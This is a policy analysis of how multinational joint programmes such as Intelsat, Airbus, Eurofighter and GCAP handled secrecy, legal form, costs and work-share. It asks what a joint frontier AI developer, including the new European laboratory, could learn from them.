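# How multinational industrial joint ventures manage secrecy, work-share and control, and what a joint frontier AI project could take from them

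## What these joint programmes are, and what a joint AI developer would be

In a multinational joint programme, several governments or government-backed firms pay for and build one product together while still competing in almost everything else. Western European states began doing this in the 1960s, when developing an airliner was starting to cost more than one national industry could afford. Other programmes followed for jet engines, fighters, enriched uranium, satellites and nuclear fusion, some of them American-led. Researchers have recently proposed the same arrangement for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the strongest that exist. In December 2026, seven European governments announced a laboratory that comes close to this arrangement.

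The partners need each other's money and skills but don't fully trust each other. A government can end up paying more than its industry gets back. Its firms can teach a competitor the skills that made them valuable partners. A foreign government with a vote on the product may use that vote at a bad moment, for instance to block an export sale that a factory needs to stay open.

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, began as such a bargain. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how European governments considered a rival system in the early 1960s, found their own technology too far behind, and settled for the best terms they could get. The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone,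 but it wanted partners because imposing a network on other countries would have spoiled its propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and because ground stations abroad needed the consent of the host governments.

Eight programmes cover most of the ways in which states and firms have handled this problem.

| Programme | Start | Partners | Product | What is secret | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
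| Intelsat | 1964 | US, European states, Canada, Japan, Australia; many others later | Communications satellites | Little between members, who had free access to inventions and technical data | Global coverage in 1969; private company since 2001 |
| Airbus | 1970 | France and West Germany, later Spain and the UK | Airliners | Each firm's design and production methods | One of the world's two big makers of airliners |
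| URENCO | 1970 | UK, Netherlands, West Germany | Enriched uranium | The design of the centrifuges | Still operating, despite a theft of designs in the 1970s |
| CFM International | 1974 | General Electric (US) and Snecma, now Safran (France) | Jet engines for airliners | The engine core, which came from a US military engine | Still operating; supplies both Airbus and Boeing |
| Eurofighter | 1986 | UK, West Germany, Italy, Spain | Typhoon fighter | Sensors, self-protection systems, software | In service since 2003 |
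| F-35 | 2001 | US, with the UK, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway | Stealth fighter | Stealth technology and source code | In service; the US removed Turkey in 2019 |
| ITER | 2006 | EU, US, Russia, China, Japan, India, South Korea | Experimental fusion reactor in France | Little; members share most of what the project learns | Under construction, years late |
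| FCAS | 2017 | France and Germany, then Spain | Fighter with accompanying drones | Know-how that each aircraft maker brought | Partners abandoned it in June 2026 |

Unlike the other programmes, CFM is a partnership between two companies, and no state owns a share by treaty. Even so, the US government decided which parts of the engine French engineers could see.

People who negotiate these programmes use a few terms that need explaining. A partner state is a government that has joined by treaty or agreement and pays for part of the programme. Its work-share is the portion of design and production that goes to its industry. At Airbus, as Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, describe it, France took avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, the UK the wings and Spain the tail. (This simplifies a little: Airbus also assembles aircraft in Hamburg.)

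Juste retour, French for "fair return", is the rule that a partner's industry gets work in proportion to what its government pays or orders. The European Space Agency applies it to contracts, so a state that pays a fifth of a programme's cost can expect its firms to win about a fifth of the work by value. Intelsat had a looser version, in which members could expect contracts in proportion to their investment only if their firms matched competitors on price and quality.

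A partner makes an in-kind contribution when it supplies finished parts or services instead of money. India, for example, supplied ITER's cryostat, the steel vessel that encloses the reactor. France is ITER's host state, meaning that the shared facility is on its territory.

A black box is a component that a partner may use without seeing how it works. General Electric built the core of CFM's first engine in the United States and shipped it to France as a finished unit, which Snecma's engineers could mount and run but not study. The core was General Electric's background technology, meaning know-how that a partner owned before the programme or developed outside it. The know-how that the two firms gained by making the core work with the French parts of the engine was jointly developed technology.

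### How a frontier AI model is made

A frontier AI developer trains the most capable AI models. It begins with data, including text, computer code, images and sound. Most of this data is on the public internet, as Abecassis, Barry and colleagues note in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). The expensive part is the material that experts write or label for training, which companies keep private.

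Pre-training comes next. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which start out random. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). The software then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the true next word more likely. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true word. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of about 1.39, 0.5 gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. Over trillions of words the error falls, and the model learns grammar, facts and much of its ability to reason.

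All this takes compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. It would need about 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips comparable to the H100, Nvidia's standard data-centre chip at the time.

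After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers address this in post-training. They train the model further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that checks the result, or another model. Evaluation follows, although in practice developers test throughout. Staff and outside testers measure what the model can do, including dangerous abilities such as helping with weapons or breaking into computer systems. In deployment, the developer runs the weights on its own servers and sells access, often through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. Some developers publish the weights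 instead, so anyone with enough chips can run them.

The costs of these stages explain the interest in pooling. Training costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of running it grows with use and is borne in the countries where the users are. Abecassis and colleagues base their case for pooling on this difference. They project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They warn that the method behind these figures is weak, and the figures may well be low, since Anthropic's chief executive had spoken of runs costing $5–10 billion as early as 2026. Designing a new aircraft is a similar fixed cost, since it doesn't depend on how many are sold.

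The secrets of an AI developer include its model weights and its training methods. Weights are the clearest case, because anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, which proposes a "CERN for AI", the former OpenAI policy researcher Brundage remarks that because weights are a list of numbers, keeping them secret is the same as protecting them from theft. Training methods are harder to define. They include the recipes for data, pre-training, reinforcement learning and running models at low cost. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading companies protect these methods mainly as trade secrets, since a patent would require publishing them.

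The staff know much of the rest, including which experiments failed and why, and they change employers often. Brundage would test splitting up this knowledge inside a joint project, so that one leaker or defector could take only part of it. The drawbacks might be serious, since researchers work worse when they cannot talk to each other, and Brundage concedes that too much splitting could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

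### The published plans

The philosopher William MacAskill set out an "Intelsat for AGI" in a research note for Forethought. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people do, more cheaply. The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply things essential to chipmaking. Taiwan would not be a founding member, to make it easier for China to join later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire existing companies to do training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

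MacAskill's main aim is a monopoly, at least for a while. A developer without close rivals can pause for a few months when something looks wrong, and a coalition makes it harder for one government to use AGI to set up a dictatorship. The United States would hold a bare majority of votes, not enough for the biggest decisions. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and the monopoly looks like the weakest of them. States outside the project would get cheap access and a share of the equity if they stopped frontier training, and lose AI-related trade if they did not. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for over a decade, but its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started only in 1971 and stayed tiny. A joint AI project would face a stronger rival in China, which already has strong developers and about 15% of the world's AI compute.

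The *Blueprint* by Abecassis and 28 co-authors, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership without the United States or China. It is written for "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and computing capacity but not enough to keep up alone. It argues that, on its own, such a country must either depend on American or Chinese systems, which the supplier can restrict or cut off, or do without them and be weaker. The partnership would have a few core research sites, pooled data centres and guaranteed access for members. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle power can match the two leaders alone, but that a group can keep some freedom of choice.

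The danger of dependency became less hypothetical in June 2026. Rose (2026), in *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, reported that G7 leaders were seeking shared access to frontier models and that the US government had instructed Anthropic to disable access to two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The *Blueprint* is less convincing when it argues that the partners could succeed. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the US and China, in the hope that the partners can "call home" many of them. But that count includes people who left long ago for American companies. The plan also assumes a steady supply of advanced chips, which in practice means American ones, so the partners would still depend on Washington for hardware.

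Belfield, at the University of Cambridge, proposes the opposite membership, a US-led partnership of allied governments and Western companies, including the chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. Allies would bring money, talent, energy and their hold on the chip supply chain. Belfield argues that the lead over China would leave time for safety work, and that a project open to scrutiny by several governments would be less likely to be used for a surprise attack, which might calm rivals. Belfield scores private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and ranks the allied one first on five, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. Belfield makes clear that these are one researcher's judgements. Ranking last on feasibility is a serious problem for a plan that needs American consent. Belfield expects the US government to make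 the decisions, while the allies would have a voice and the option of leaving.

*Airbus for AI*, by Tan and colleagues, focuses more on customers than on superintelligence. It proposes that countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan, France, South Korea and the UK combine their existing laboratories and national champions, for instance France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, into one Public AI Company. The members would share pre-training, computing capacity and a brand, and sell through one API instead of twenty. National companies would then adapt the common model to their own languages and run it in their own data centres, much as national airlines once bought and flew the same Airbus. The project would start with a handful of laboratories and existing open models, and would set no permanent national quotas for contributions.

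Governments have so far done less than any of these plans ask. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, measures that would supervise models built by others. The closest move towards joint development came on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission as the initiators of a European Future AI Initiative, which will combine public computing capacity with private investment in a new laboratory.

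Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes the European laboratory as non-profit and puts private pledges at €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models, with initial funding of over €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027. A billion euros is less than half of what Abecassis and colleagues project a single leading training run will cost that year, though the public computing time may close part of the gap. The non-profit form also raises a concern from Tan and colleagues, who expect research consortia to lack both the incentive to make a product and access to capital. No intergovernmental frontier AI developer is currently operating, and the European laboratory is the closest to one.

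### Whether the comparison holds

Writers on a joint AI project used to reach for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Belfield finds CERN and ITER misleading because they are scientific projects of little military value, which is why rivals can sit in them together. A frontier model is a strategic asset that someone will try to steal. Belfield therefore prefers the F-35, where the partners fall into three tiers and a larger payment buys more technology, more chance to bid for work and earlier delivery. (Belfield gives the programme's initial R&D cost as $400 billion. That is closer to the bill for developing and buying the whole American fleet.)

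The Forethought history of Intelsat questions both older models on the grounds that AGI will have mostly commercial uses. Tan and colleagues compare the AI market to the one Airbus entered, which two American firms dominated and where a single new aircraft could ruin its maker. The industrial ventures all build products with both commercial and strategic value, and their partners, unlike CERN's, want to keep some information from each other.

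Tan and colleagues also list where their comparison fails. An airliner design lasted for decades, while AI developers release new models every few months. In the 1960s a few national airlines bought most jets, so governments could more or less guarantee demand, which they cannot do for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Nobody could copy a Boeing 707, whereas a newcomer to AI can download a strong open model and build on it.

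*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes a sharper criticism. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in every sector, that it has no scarce input like enriched uranium that a group of states could withhold, and that its value increases gradually, whereas even one crude atomic bomb changes a country's position immediately. The commentary criticises the idea of an international agency that controls AI the way inspectors control nuclear material, not the idea of a joint developer. But its point about inputs applies to any plan that relies on keeping others out, and most of all to MacAskill's.

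Belfield argues that control of the chip supply could protect a joint developer, because many steps in chipmaking have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while each of the goods on the nuclear export-control lists has six to 59 manufacturers. AI Frontiers replies that smugglers already get advanced chips into China and that the suppliers' lead is temporary. Both can be right, since a chip monopoly might protect a joint developer only for some years. A treaty would have to specify what happens after that.

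Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI and concluded that a precedent can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly. It supplies vocabulary and makes ambitious proposals discussable, and people can learn from how a mechanism would fail for AI. Hatz also co-wrote the *Blueprint*, so this verdict is not quite neutral. One failure in the review is directly relevant to the two US-led plans. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic technology under an international body. The Soviet Union refused, on one reading because it saw the plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

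The differences between the technologies matter more for some mechanisms than for others. A voting rule works in much the same way whether the members own a wing factory or a data centre, but a black box may not protect model weights as well as it protects an engine core. To copy a sealed engine core, a partner would need special alloys, a foundry and years of trial and error, whereas a partner who copies a file of weights has the finished product.

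## Choosing the legal form and who runs the work

Partner states have to settle who will employ the engineers, own the factories and cover any losses before they can divide the work. The legal form determines most of this. Joint programmes have used four forms, and Airbus and Intelsat each switched from one to another when the original became a burden.

| Form | Who does the work | Who carries a loss | Example |
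|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership of national firms | Each firm, in its own factories | The member firms, without limit at Airbus | Airbus, 1970–2001 |
| Jointly owned company | One company under one management | Shareholders, up to what they invested | Airbus since 2001 |
| Treaty organisation with its own staff | The organisation and its contractors | The members | Intelsat from 1979, ITER |
| Government body with a hired manager | A private company and its contractors | The members | Intelsat until the 1970s |

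Some programmes mix them. URENCO, for example, is a jointly owned company with a treaty committee of governments above it.

### Airbus: from partnership to company

Aérospatiale of France and Deutsche Airbus of West Germany set up Airbus Industrie in December 1970 as a *groupement d'intérêt économique* (GIE), and each held half. France had introduced this legal form in 1967 for companies that wanted to pool one activity and stay independent in everything else. CASA of Spain joined in 1971 and British Aerospace in 1979, which left the French and German members with 37.9% each, the British with 20% and the Spanish with 4.2%.

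A GIE needs no capital, but its members answer for all its debts without limit. This guarantee helped sell aircraft, because an airline buying from a newcomer knew that several national firms, and in practice their governments, stood behind it. The members also gave up very little, since they kept their factories, engineers and methods while a central staff in Toulouse handled sales, customer support and design coordination.

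The owners were also the subcontractors, which created a conflict of interest. Each member built its sections of the aircraft and sold them to the partnership at a negotiated price. The partnership sold the finished aircraft and divided the profit or loss according to the members' shares. Suppose British Aerospace, which held 20%, added $1 million to the price of a set of wings. It would collect the full amount as a supplier but bear only $200,000 of the resulting fall in the partnership's profit, so it would come out $800,000 ahead at its partners' expense. CASA, with 4.2%, would keep $958,000 of the same increase. Each member therefore had reason to hide its real costs, and the central staff could not tell what an Airbus cost to build or which factory was the most expensive.

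Airbus could tolerate this while it was breaking into the market with government loans. By the late 1990s it was winning about as many orders as Boeing. Boeing's managers could move work between plants or close one, but Airbus's managers in Toulouse could not, because the plants belonged to the members. The members agreed in 1997 to form a company, then spent more than three years arguing about what each factory was worth and who would own the new company. The A380, an airliner that would cost more than $10 billion to develop, made a decision urgent.

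In July 2000 the French, German and Spanish members merged into one group, EADS. In 2001 EADS and BAE Systems (formerly British Aerospace) put their Airbus factories and design offices into a single company, owned 80% by EADS and 20% by BAE. From then on, a shareholder had little to gain by hiding the costs of a wing plant, because the joint company owned the plant. Shares were also easier to sell than a place in a partnership. BAE sold its 20% to EADS in 2006 for €2.75 billion, and the wing factories stayed in Britain.

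States still had strong influence over EADS. A shareholders' pact gave joint control to the French state and the Lagardère group on one side and the carmaker Daimler on the other. In October 2012 a plan to merge EADS with BAE collapsed, mainly because the German government opposed it, and two months later the main shareholders agreed to scrap the pact. Under the rules that took effect in April 2013, France and Germany could each hold about 12% and Spain about 4%. Their combined stake stayed below 30%, the level at which Dutch law (EADS had its legal seat in the Netherlands) would have required them to bid for the whole company. The three states gave up their veto over strategy and any right to appoint directors, and the company's articles barred any other shareholder from holding more than 15%.

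France and Germany kept a narrower safeguard for defence. The company, now called Airbus, moved sensitive French military assets into a French subsidiary and German ones into a German subsidiary. Each government can approve or reject three outside directors of its national subsidiary, but it cannot propose them. The French state therefore has some say over who supervises the company's work on ballistic missiles, but no special say over how many airliners to build.

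It's hard to see how Airbus could have started as a company, because in 1970 neither government would have handed its aircraft industry to a common management. The partnership gave the firms thirty years to get used to each other, but it also left them with poor information about costs throughout.

### Intelsat: a hired manager, then a staff of its own

Intelsat had central management from the beginning and widened the members' control later. As Forethought describes it, the US government argued for much of 1961 about who should own the planned satellite system. The Defense Department preferred a private owner because it feared that legislation would take too long. The State Department wanted a public one, which could negotiate with foreign governments and would look better abroad, and the Justice Department worried about a monopoly. Congress settled on a private company under public influence,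 COMSAT, which it created through the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. Half of COMSAT's shares were for telecommunications carriers and half for the general public. Carriers and public shareholders each had six of the fifteen board seats, and the President appointed the other three directors.

COMSAT raised $200 million from its first sale of shares, and investors wanted more shares than it offered. When the partner states signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat in 1964, the project already had a manager, money and a satellite on order. A committee of the members, with votes weighted by use of the system, made the big decisions. COMSAT ran the network and bought the technology from outside companies by competitive tender. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the system covered every continent by 1969.

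The weak point was that COMSAT ran the system and, as the American member of Intelsat, also cast more than half the votes on the committee that supervised it. The allies accepted this partly because the interim agreements obliged the United States to call new negotiations. Those opened in February 1969 and produced the permanent agreements in May 1971, which took effect in February 1973. The permanent agreements transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, with a transition period that ran until 1979.

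Intelsat thus became a treaty organisation with its own staff. The advantages of this form are mostly political. The staff work for the organisation, not the largest member, one partner can't sell the organisation or merge it with a national firm, and governments that would never buy shares in an American company can join. But parliaments usually have to ratify the treaty, and a charter is hard to change later. Because Intelsat had rules against price discrimination, when competitors forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it could have charged far more. Forethought counts this among the reasons developed countries stopped supporting the organisation and members privatised it in 2001.

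### An agency facing a company: Eurofighter and GCAP

Fighter programmes have another difficulty because the partner states are the only customers at first. If each state signed contracts with its own firms, they would end up with several different aircraft. The Eurofighter partners therefore created a single buyer and a single seller. The buyer is NETMA, the NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency, staffed by officials from the four governments. The seller is Eurofighter GmbH, a German company owned by the manufacturers. Airbus now holds 46% (its German and Spanish parts combined), BAE 33% and Leonardo of Italy 21%.

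NETMA signs one contract on behalf of four air forces, which keeps their requirements aligned. Eurofighter GmbH, however, resembles the old Airbus partnership in that it passes most of the work to its shareholders, who keep their factories and know their costs better than it does. NETMA contracts for the engines directly with Eurojet, a separate company owned by four engine makers.

The UK, Italy and Japan kept the pairing but simplified it for the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which they launched in December 2022. A treaty they signed a year later created the GCAP International Government Organisation (GIGO) as the customer for all three. In 2025 BAE, Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement Co. formed its industry counterpart, Edgewing, a joint venture in which each holds a third. Edgewing is responsible for designing the whole aircraft and hires the electronics and engine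 consortia itself, so GIGO can hold a single contractor accountable if the parts do not fit together.

The simpler structure did not protect GCAP from delays in its members' budgets. *Multibillion-dollar contract secures 'major step forward' for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026) reports that the programme waited for months in 2026 because the British government had not published its defence investment plan. The partners kept work going with a stop-gap contract of £686 million that ran out on 30 June. Japan's prime minister reportedly threatened to cancel a visit to Britain. Britain published the plan on the day the stop-gap contract expired, with £8.6 billion for GCAP over four years, and on 3 July the three governments gave Edgewing an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion.

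In September Edgewing gave the electronics consortium an 18-month contract, according to WebWire's *GCAP Electronics Evolution receives contract to deliver sensing and communications capability*. Singsit (2026), in *Edgewing opens Turin hub for GCAP fighter programme*, reported a new engineering site in Italy in October. The delivery target is still 2035. GCAP's progress looks good next to that of FCAS, the Franco-German-Spanish fighter that its partners abandoned in June. But the main contract ends around the start of 2028, and a funding delay by one government could hold up the other two again.

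### Hire a laboratory, found one or fund a consortium

An AI project could take any of these forms. Tan and colleagues leave the choice open between an Airbus-style merger, a co-operative like the early Visa card network and a looser federation, and they expect a custom arrangement to work best. In a partnership of national laboratories, a French member that trained the shared model in its own data centre and billed the others for chip-hours would gain by overcharging, the same temptation the Airbus partners faced. An auditor could check the bill for chip-hours against a market price, which did not exist for Airbus wings. Charges for a senior researcher's time or a cleaned data set would be much harder to check.

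Whatever the form, somebody has to train the model, and the partners have three ways to arrange that.

**Hiring an existing laboratory** comes closest to the COMSAT arrangement, and it is how MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would work. The laboratory already has a team, working code and the experience of earlier failures. The strongest laboratories are American, and a foreign partner could suddenly lose access to their models, as the US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic to disable access to two models shows. European laboratories are weaker. Multiverse Computing's *Introducing Quasar 438B* gives scores on an index of nine tests: 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 43 for Multiverse's own Quasar and 30 for Mistral Medium 3.5.

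Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, reports that ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini and two other large organisations have bought several years of computing capacity in advance from data centres that Mistral is still planning. A government contract could work in the same way.

A hired laboratory can also be sold. Tan and colleagues mention Silo, a Finnish AI company that had benefited from Finnish and EU supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it. Rules like those of Airbus from 2013 could prevent this. Articles of association that stop any shareholder from going above 15% would block a takeover, and a separate subsidiary for security-sensitive work, with directors whom the governments can reject, would protect what states care about most. Private investors would probably want compensation, since a cap on ownership lowers the price at which they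 can sell.

**Founding a new laboratory** avoids these problems. The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. It recommends a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that the EU can create by regulation under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. No new treaty would need ratifying, and the EU already uses this form for EuroHPC, which pools money for supercomputers. A board of member countries would have the final say, advised by two independent expert boards, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and one on scaling up and releasing its systems. The UK, Switzerland and Canada could join from the start. CFG estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years.

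A later paper, CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, backs a public-private non-profit. Unlike commercial laboratories, which have to release products constantly, a non-profit could spend longer on unproven methods that might make models more reliable, then hand successful projects over to private capital. But people who can train frontier models are scarce. Abecassis and colleagues observe that Meta, which had plenty of chips and data, appears to have struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers. A new public laboratory would face the same shortage from the start and have less money to fix it.

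It would also start late. CFG was writing about a plan by France, Germany and the European Commission to launch such a laboratory in the first quarter of 2026. The laboratory that seven governments announced in December 2026 appears to be the same project, more than a year behind schedule.

**Funding a consortium** is the cheapest way to start, and the EU has tried it. In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC opened a competition to train one open model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters (weights) (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The model has to work in all 24 official EU languages.

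Domyn put the consortium together specifically for the competition, according to Trabucchi's *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. One partner is Germany's Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large network of applied research institutes (Petryszyn 2026, *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT*). Domyn has some experience at this scale, with two earlier models of 355 billion and 263 billion parameters (heise online, *400 Billion Parameter Model*).

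Four months from call to winner is quick for a public programme, but the prize is small. The winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, which Domyn (2026) calls one of the largest allocations the EU has made. JUPITER, the EuroHPC machine in Germany, has 24,000 AI chips. If all of EuroHPC came to 100,000 such chips, the award would equal at most 2,500 of them. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, with training software that reaches 40% of that peak, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, roughly what Belfield estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023.

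Domyn also has its own machine, Colosseum, in southern Italy. It contains close to 6,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and draws about 7 megawatts, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt*. Domyn raised about $1.1 billion to expand it. Neither the Commission nor Domyn mentions Colosseum in connection with the EUROPA award, which covers only EuroHPC time. Using Colosseum as well would help a good deal, but the project would still have far less computing power than the largest sites.

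OpenEuroLLM, an older EU consortium, is typical of what the research model delivers. It publishes its data, code and documentation, which few commercial laboratories do. Its largest training run so far is for a 32-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues attribute the weak incentives of such consortia to their structure, in which twenty teams with separate research agendas share a fixed budget. EUROPA answers part of that criticism by having one leader and one product, but it has no obvious source of funding for a second model.

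### What a joint developer would cost

Year by year, the costs that Abecassis and colleagues project rise as follows.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projections start from the estimated costs of two xAI models, Grok 4 for training and Grok 3 for hardware, and assume that costs keep growing at their past rates of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times a year for clusters. They exclude salaries and cover a single run or cluster, though a leading laboratory may pay for several of each in a year. One run and one new cluster each year from 2026 to 2028 would cost almost $48 billion in total, which makes CFG's €30–35 billion over three years look reasonable.

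The cluster projections are already out of date. *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (Winer, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, held the equivalent of about 1.475 million H100 chips in October 2026. CFG estimates that buying and connecting about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each equivalent to roughly five H100s, costs €400 million. At that price, the chips in Memphis would cost about €24 billion, more than the projection for 2028. Several companies use the site, including Anthropic, so it is not one developer's training cluster. Epoch AI estimates the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

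Public purchases in Europe are much smaller. EuroHPC and six countries are jointly paying for LUMI-AI, a €388 million supercomputer in Finland (Stanciuc 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). That is less than a tenth of what Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading cluster of 2026. The purchase shows that several governments can buy one machine together, though buying it is the easiest part of a joint project.

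The shares of world compute have also shifted. Abecassis and colleagues' *Blueprint* gave the United States about 75%, China 15% and the EU 5%, taking the first two figures from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of known chip clusters. A later Epoch AI estimate, based on chip sales, gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11% measured by electricity use, which is higher because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. The American lead is therefore probably larger than the *Blueprint* suggested, and a partnership without the United States would begin further behind.

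Europe's share is still about 5%, or 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Winer added up the sites behind that figure and found that the 27 EU member states account for only 1,074 megawatts. Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and the UK have the other 980, including 656 in Norway. None of those four countries is among the initiators of the new European laboratory, so almost half of the continent's AI capacity lies outside the group. Private owners inside the group would still have to agree to sell.

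Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, since cloud customers and other companies use a great deal of it. This helps smaller players, because a joint developer has to match the compute of one laboratory, which is less than the American total. But Epoch AI expects the top laboratories to take a growing share, so the amount to match is rising.

### Whether a consortium would be too slow

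Critics of joint development can use these numbers to argue that governments will never keep up. Intelsat was a fast programme, and it needed five years to cover the globe. According to Stanford HAI (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, a rate that would multiply it almost 400-fold in five years. Europe 2031 expects growth to slow but still forecasts a twelvefold increase, from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 in 2031. CFG, which supports a joint laboratory, says the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5 times every year. At that rate, the cost would rise about twelvefold while a partnership spent two years negotiating.

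Private builders also work faster. SpaceX says it brought the first part of Colossus 2 online in 91 days, compared with an industry norm of about two years for a 100-megawatt site. The Commission chose EUROPA to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters, and three months later, in September 2026, Multiverse Computing announced Quasar, which already had 438 billion.

Supporters of joint development reply that past ventures were slow because of how governments ran them, and that a better design would avoid the delays. Abecassis and colleagues want member states to oversee appointed leaders who make the operating decisions without long rounds of consensus. CFG also warns against consensus. Tan and colleagues propose that the company start small with open models, which would also give it users before it tried to train a leading model of its own. Abecassis and colleagues add that a partnership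 need not build the best model to be worthwhile. DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier with less money, and guaranteed access to a model slightly behind the best may be enough for a government's hospitals or army.

COMSAT's history supports part of this reply. Intelsat moved fast because COMSAT had the money and a satellite on order before the partners signed anything, and because the partners put off the hardest questions about control until the system worked. An AI partnership could do the same with an interim agreement, an existing manager and a fixed date for renegotiation. It would have to accept that the manager, like COMSAT, might be very hard to replace by then.

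Operating autonomy does not protect a joint venture from late funding, though. In the spring of 2026 Edgewing had a clear mandate, a single customer and a design under way, but it was still working under a stop-gap contract because one of three governments had not finished its budget. A fighter due in 2035 can absorb a delay of a few months, but an AI developer that missed its place in the queue for chips might lose a whole generation of models. Its founders would therefore need to commit several years of funding at the start, in a way that a later finance minister could not easily undo.

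## Dividing the work among the partners

Governments that put billions into a joint programme want some of the money back as jobs, orders and skills, and their parliaments tend to insist on it. Juste retour, which ties each country's share of the work to its payments or orders, is the strictest way to arrange this. Eurofighter has used the rule since the 1980s, and British auditors have examined the results several times, so the programme is a good case for studying what the rule costs.

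### How Eurofighter counts shares

The partners tied each country's share of the work to the number of aircraft it planned to buy. In the 1980s the UK and West Germany each planned to buy 250, Italy 165 and Spain 100, for a total of 765. The UK's 250 aircraft were 32.7% of that total, so British industry could claim about a third of the development work.

Then the Cold War ended and all four governments cut their orders. The agreements they signed in December 1997 assumed 232 British aircraft, 180 German, 121 Italian and 87 Spanish. A minister's answer in Hansard (1999), the official record of the British Parliament, gives the new British share as 232 out of 620, or 37.42%. The UK's share of the work rose by almost five percentage points even though it ordered 18 fewer aircraft, because Germany cut its order by 70.

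*Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain* (Matthews and Al-Saadi, 2021) lists what the four countries had ordered by 2021 and their shares of the work at the time.

| Country | 1980s plan | Share of plan | 1997 orders | Share of orders | Orders by 2021 | Share of orders | Actual work-share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 250 | 32.7% | 232 | 37.4% | 160 | 31.3% | 37.5% |
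| Germany | 250 | 32.7% | 180 | 29.0% | 181 | 35.4% | 30% |
| Italy | 165 | 21.6% | 121 | 19.5% | 96 | 18.8% | 19.5% |
| Spain | 100 | 13.1% | 87 | 14.0% | 74 | 14.5% | 13% |

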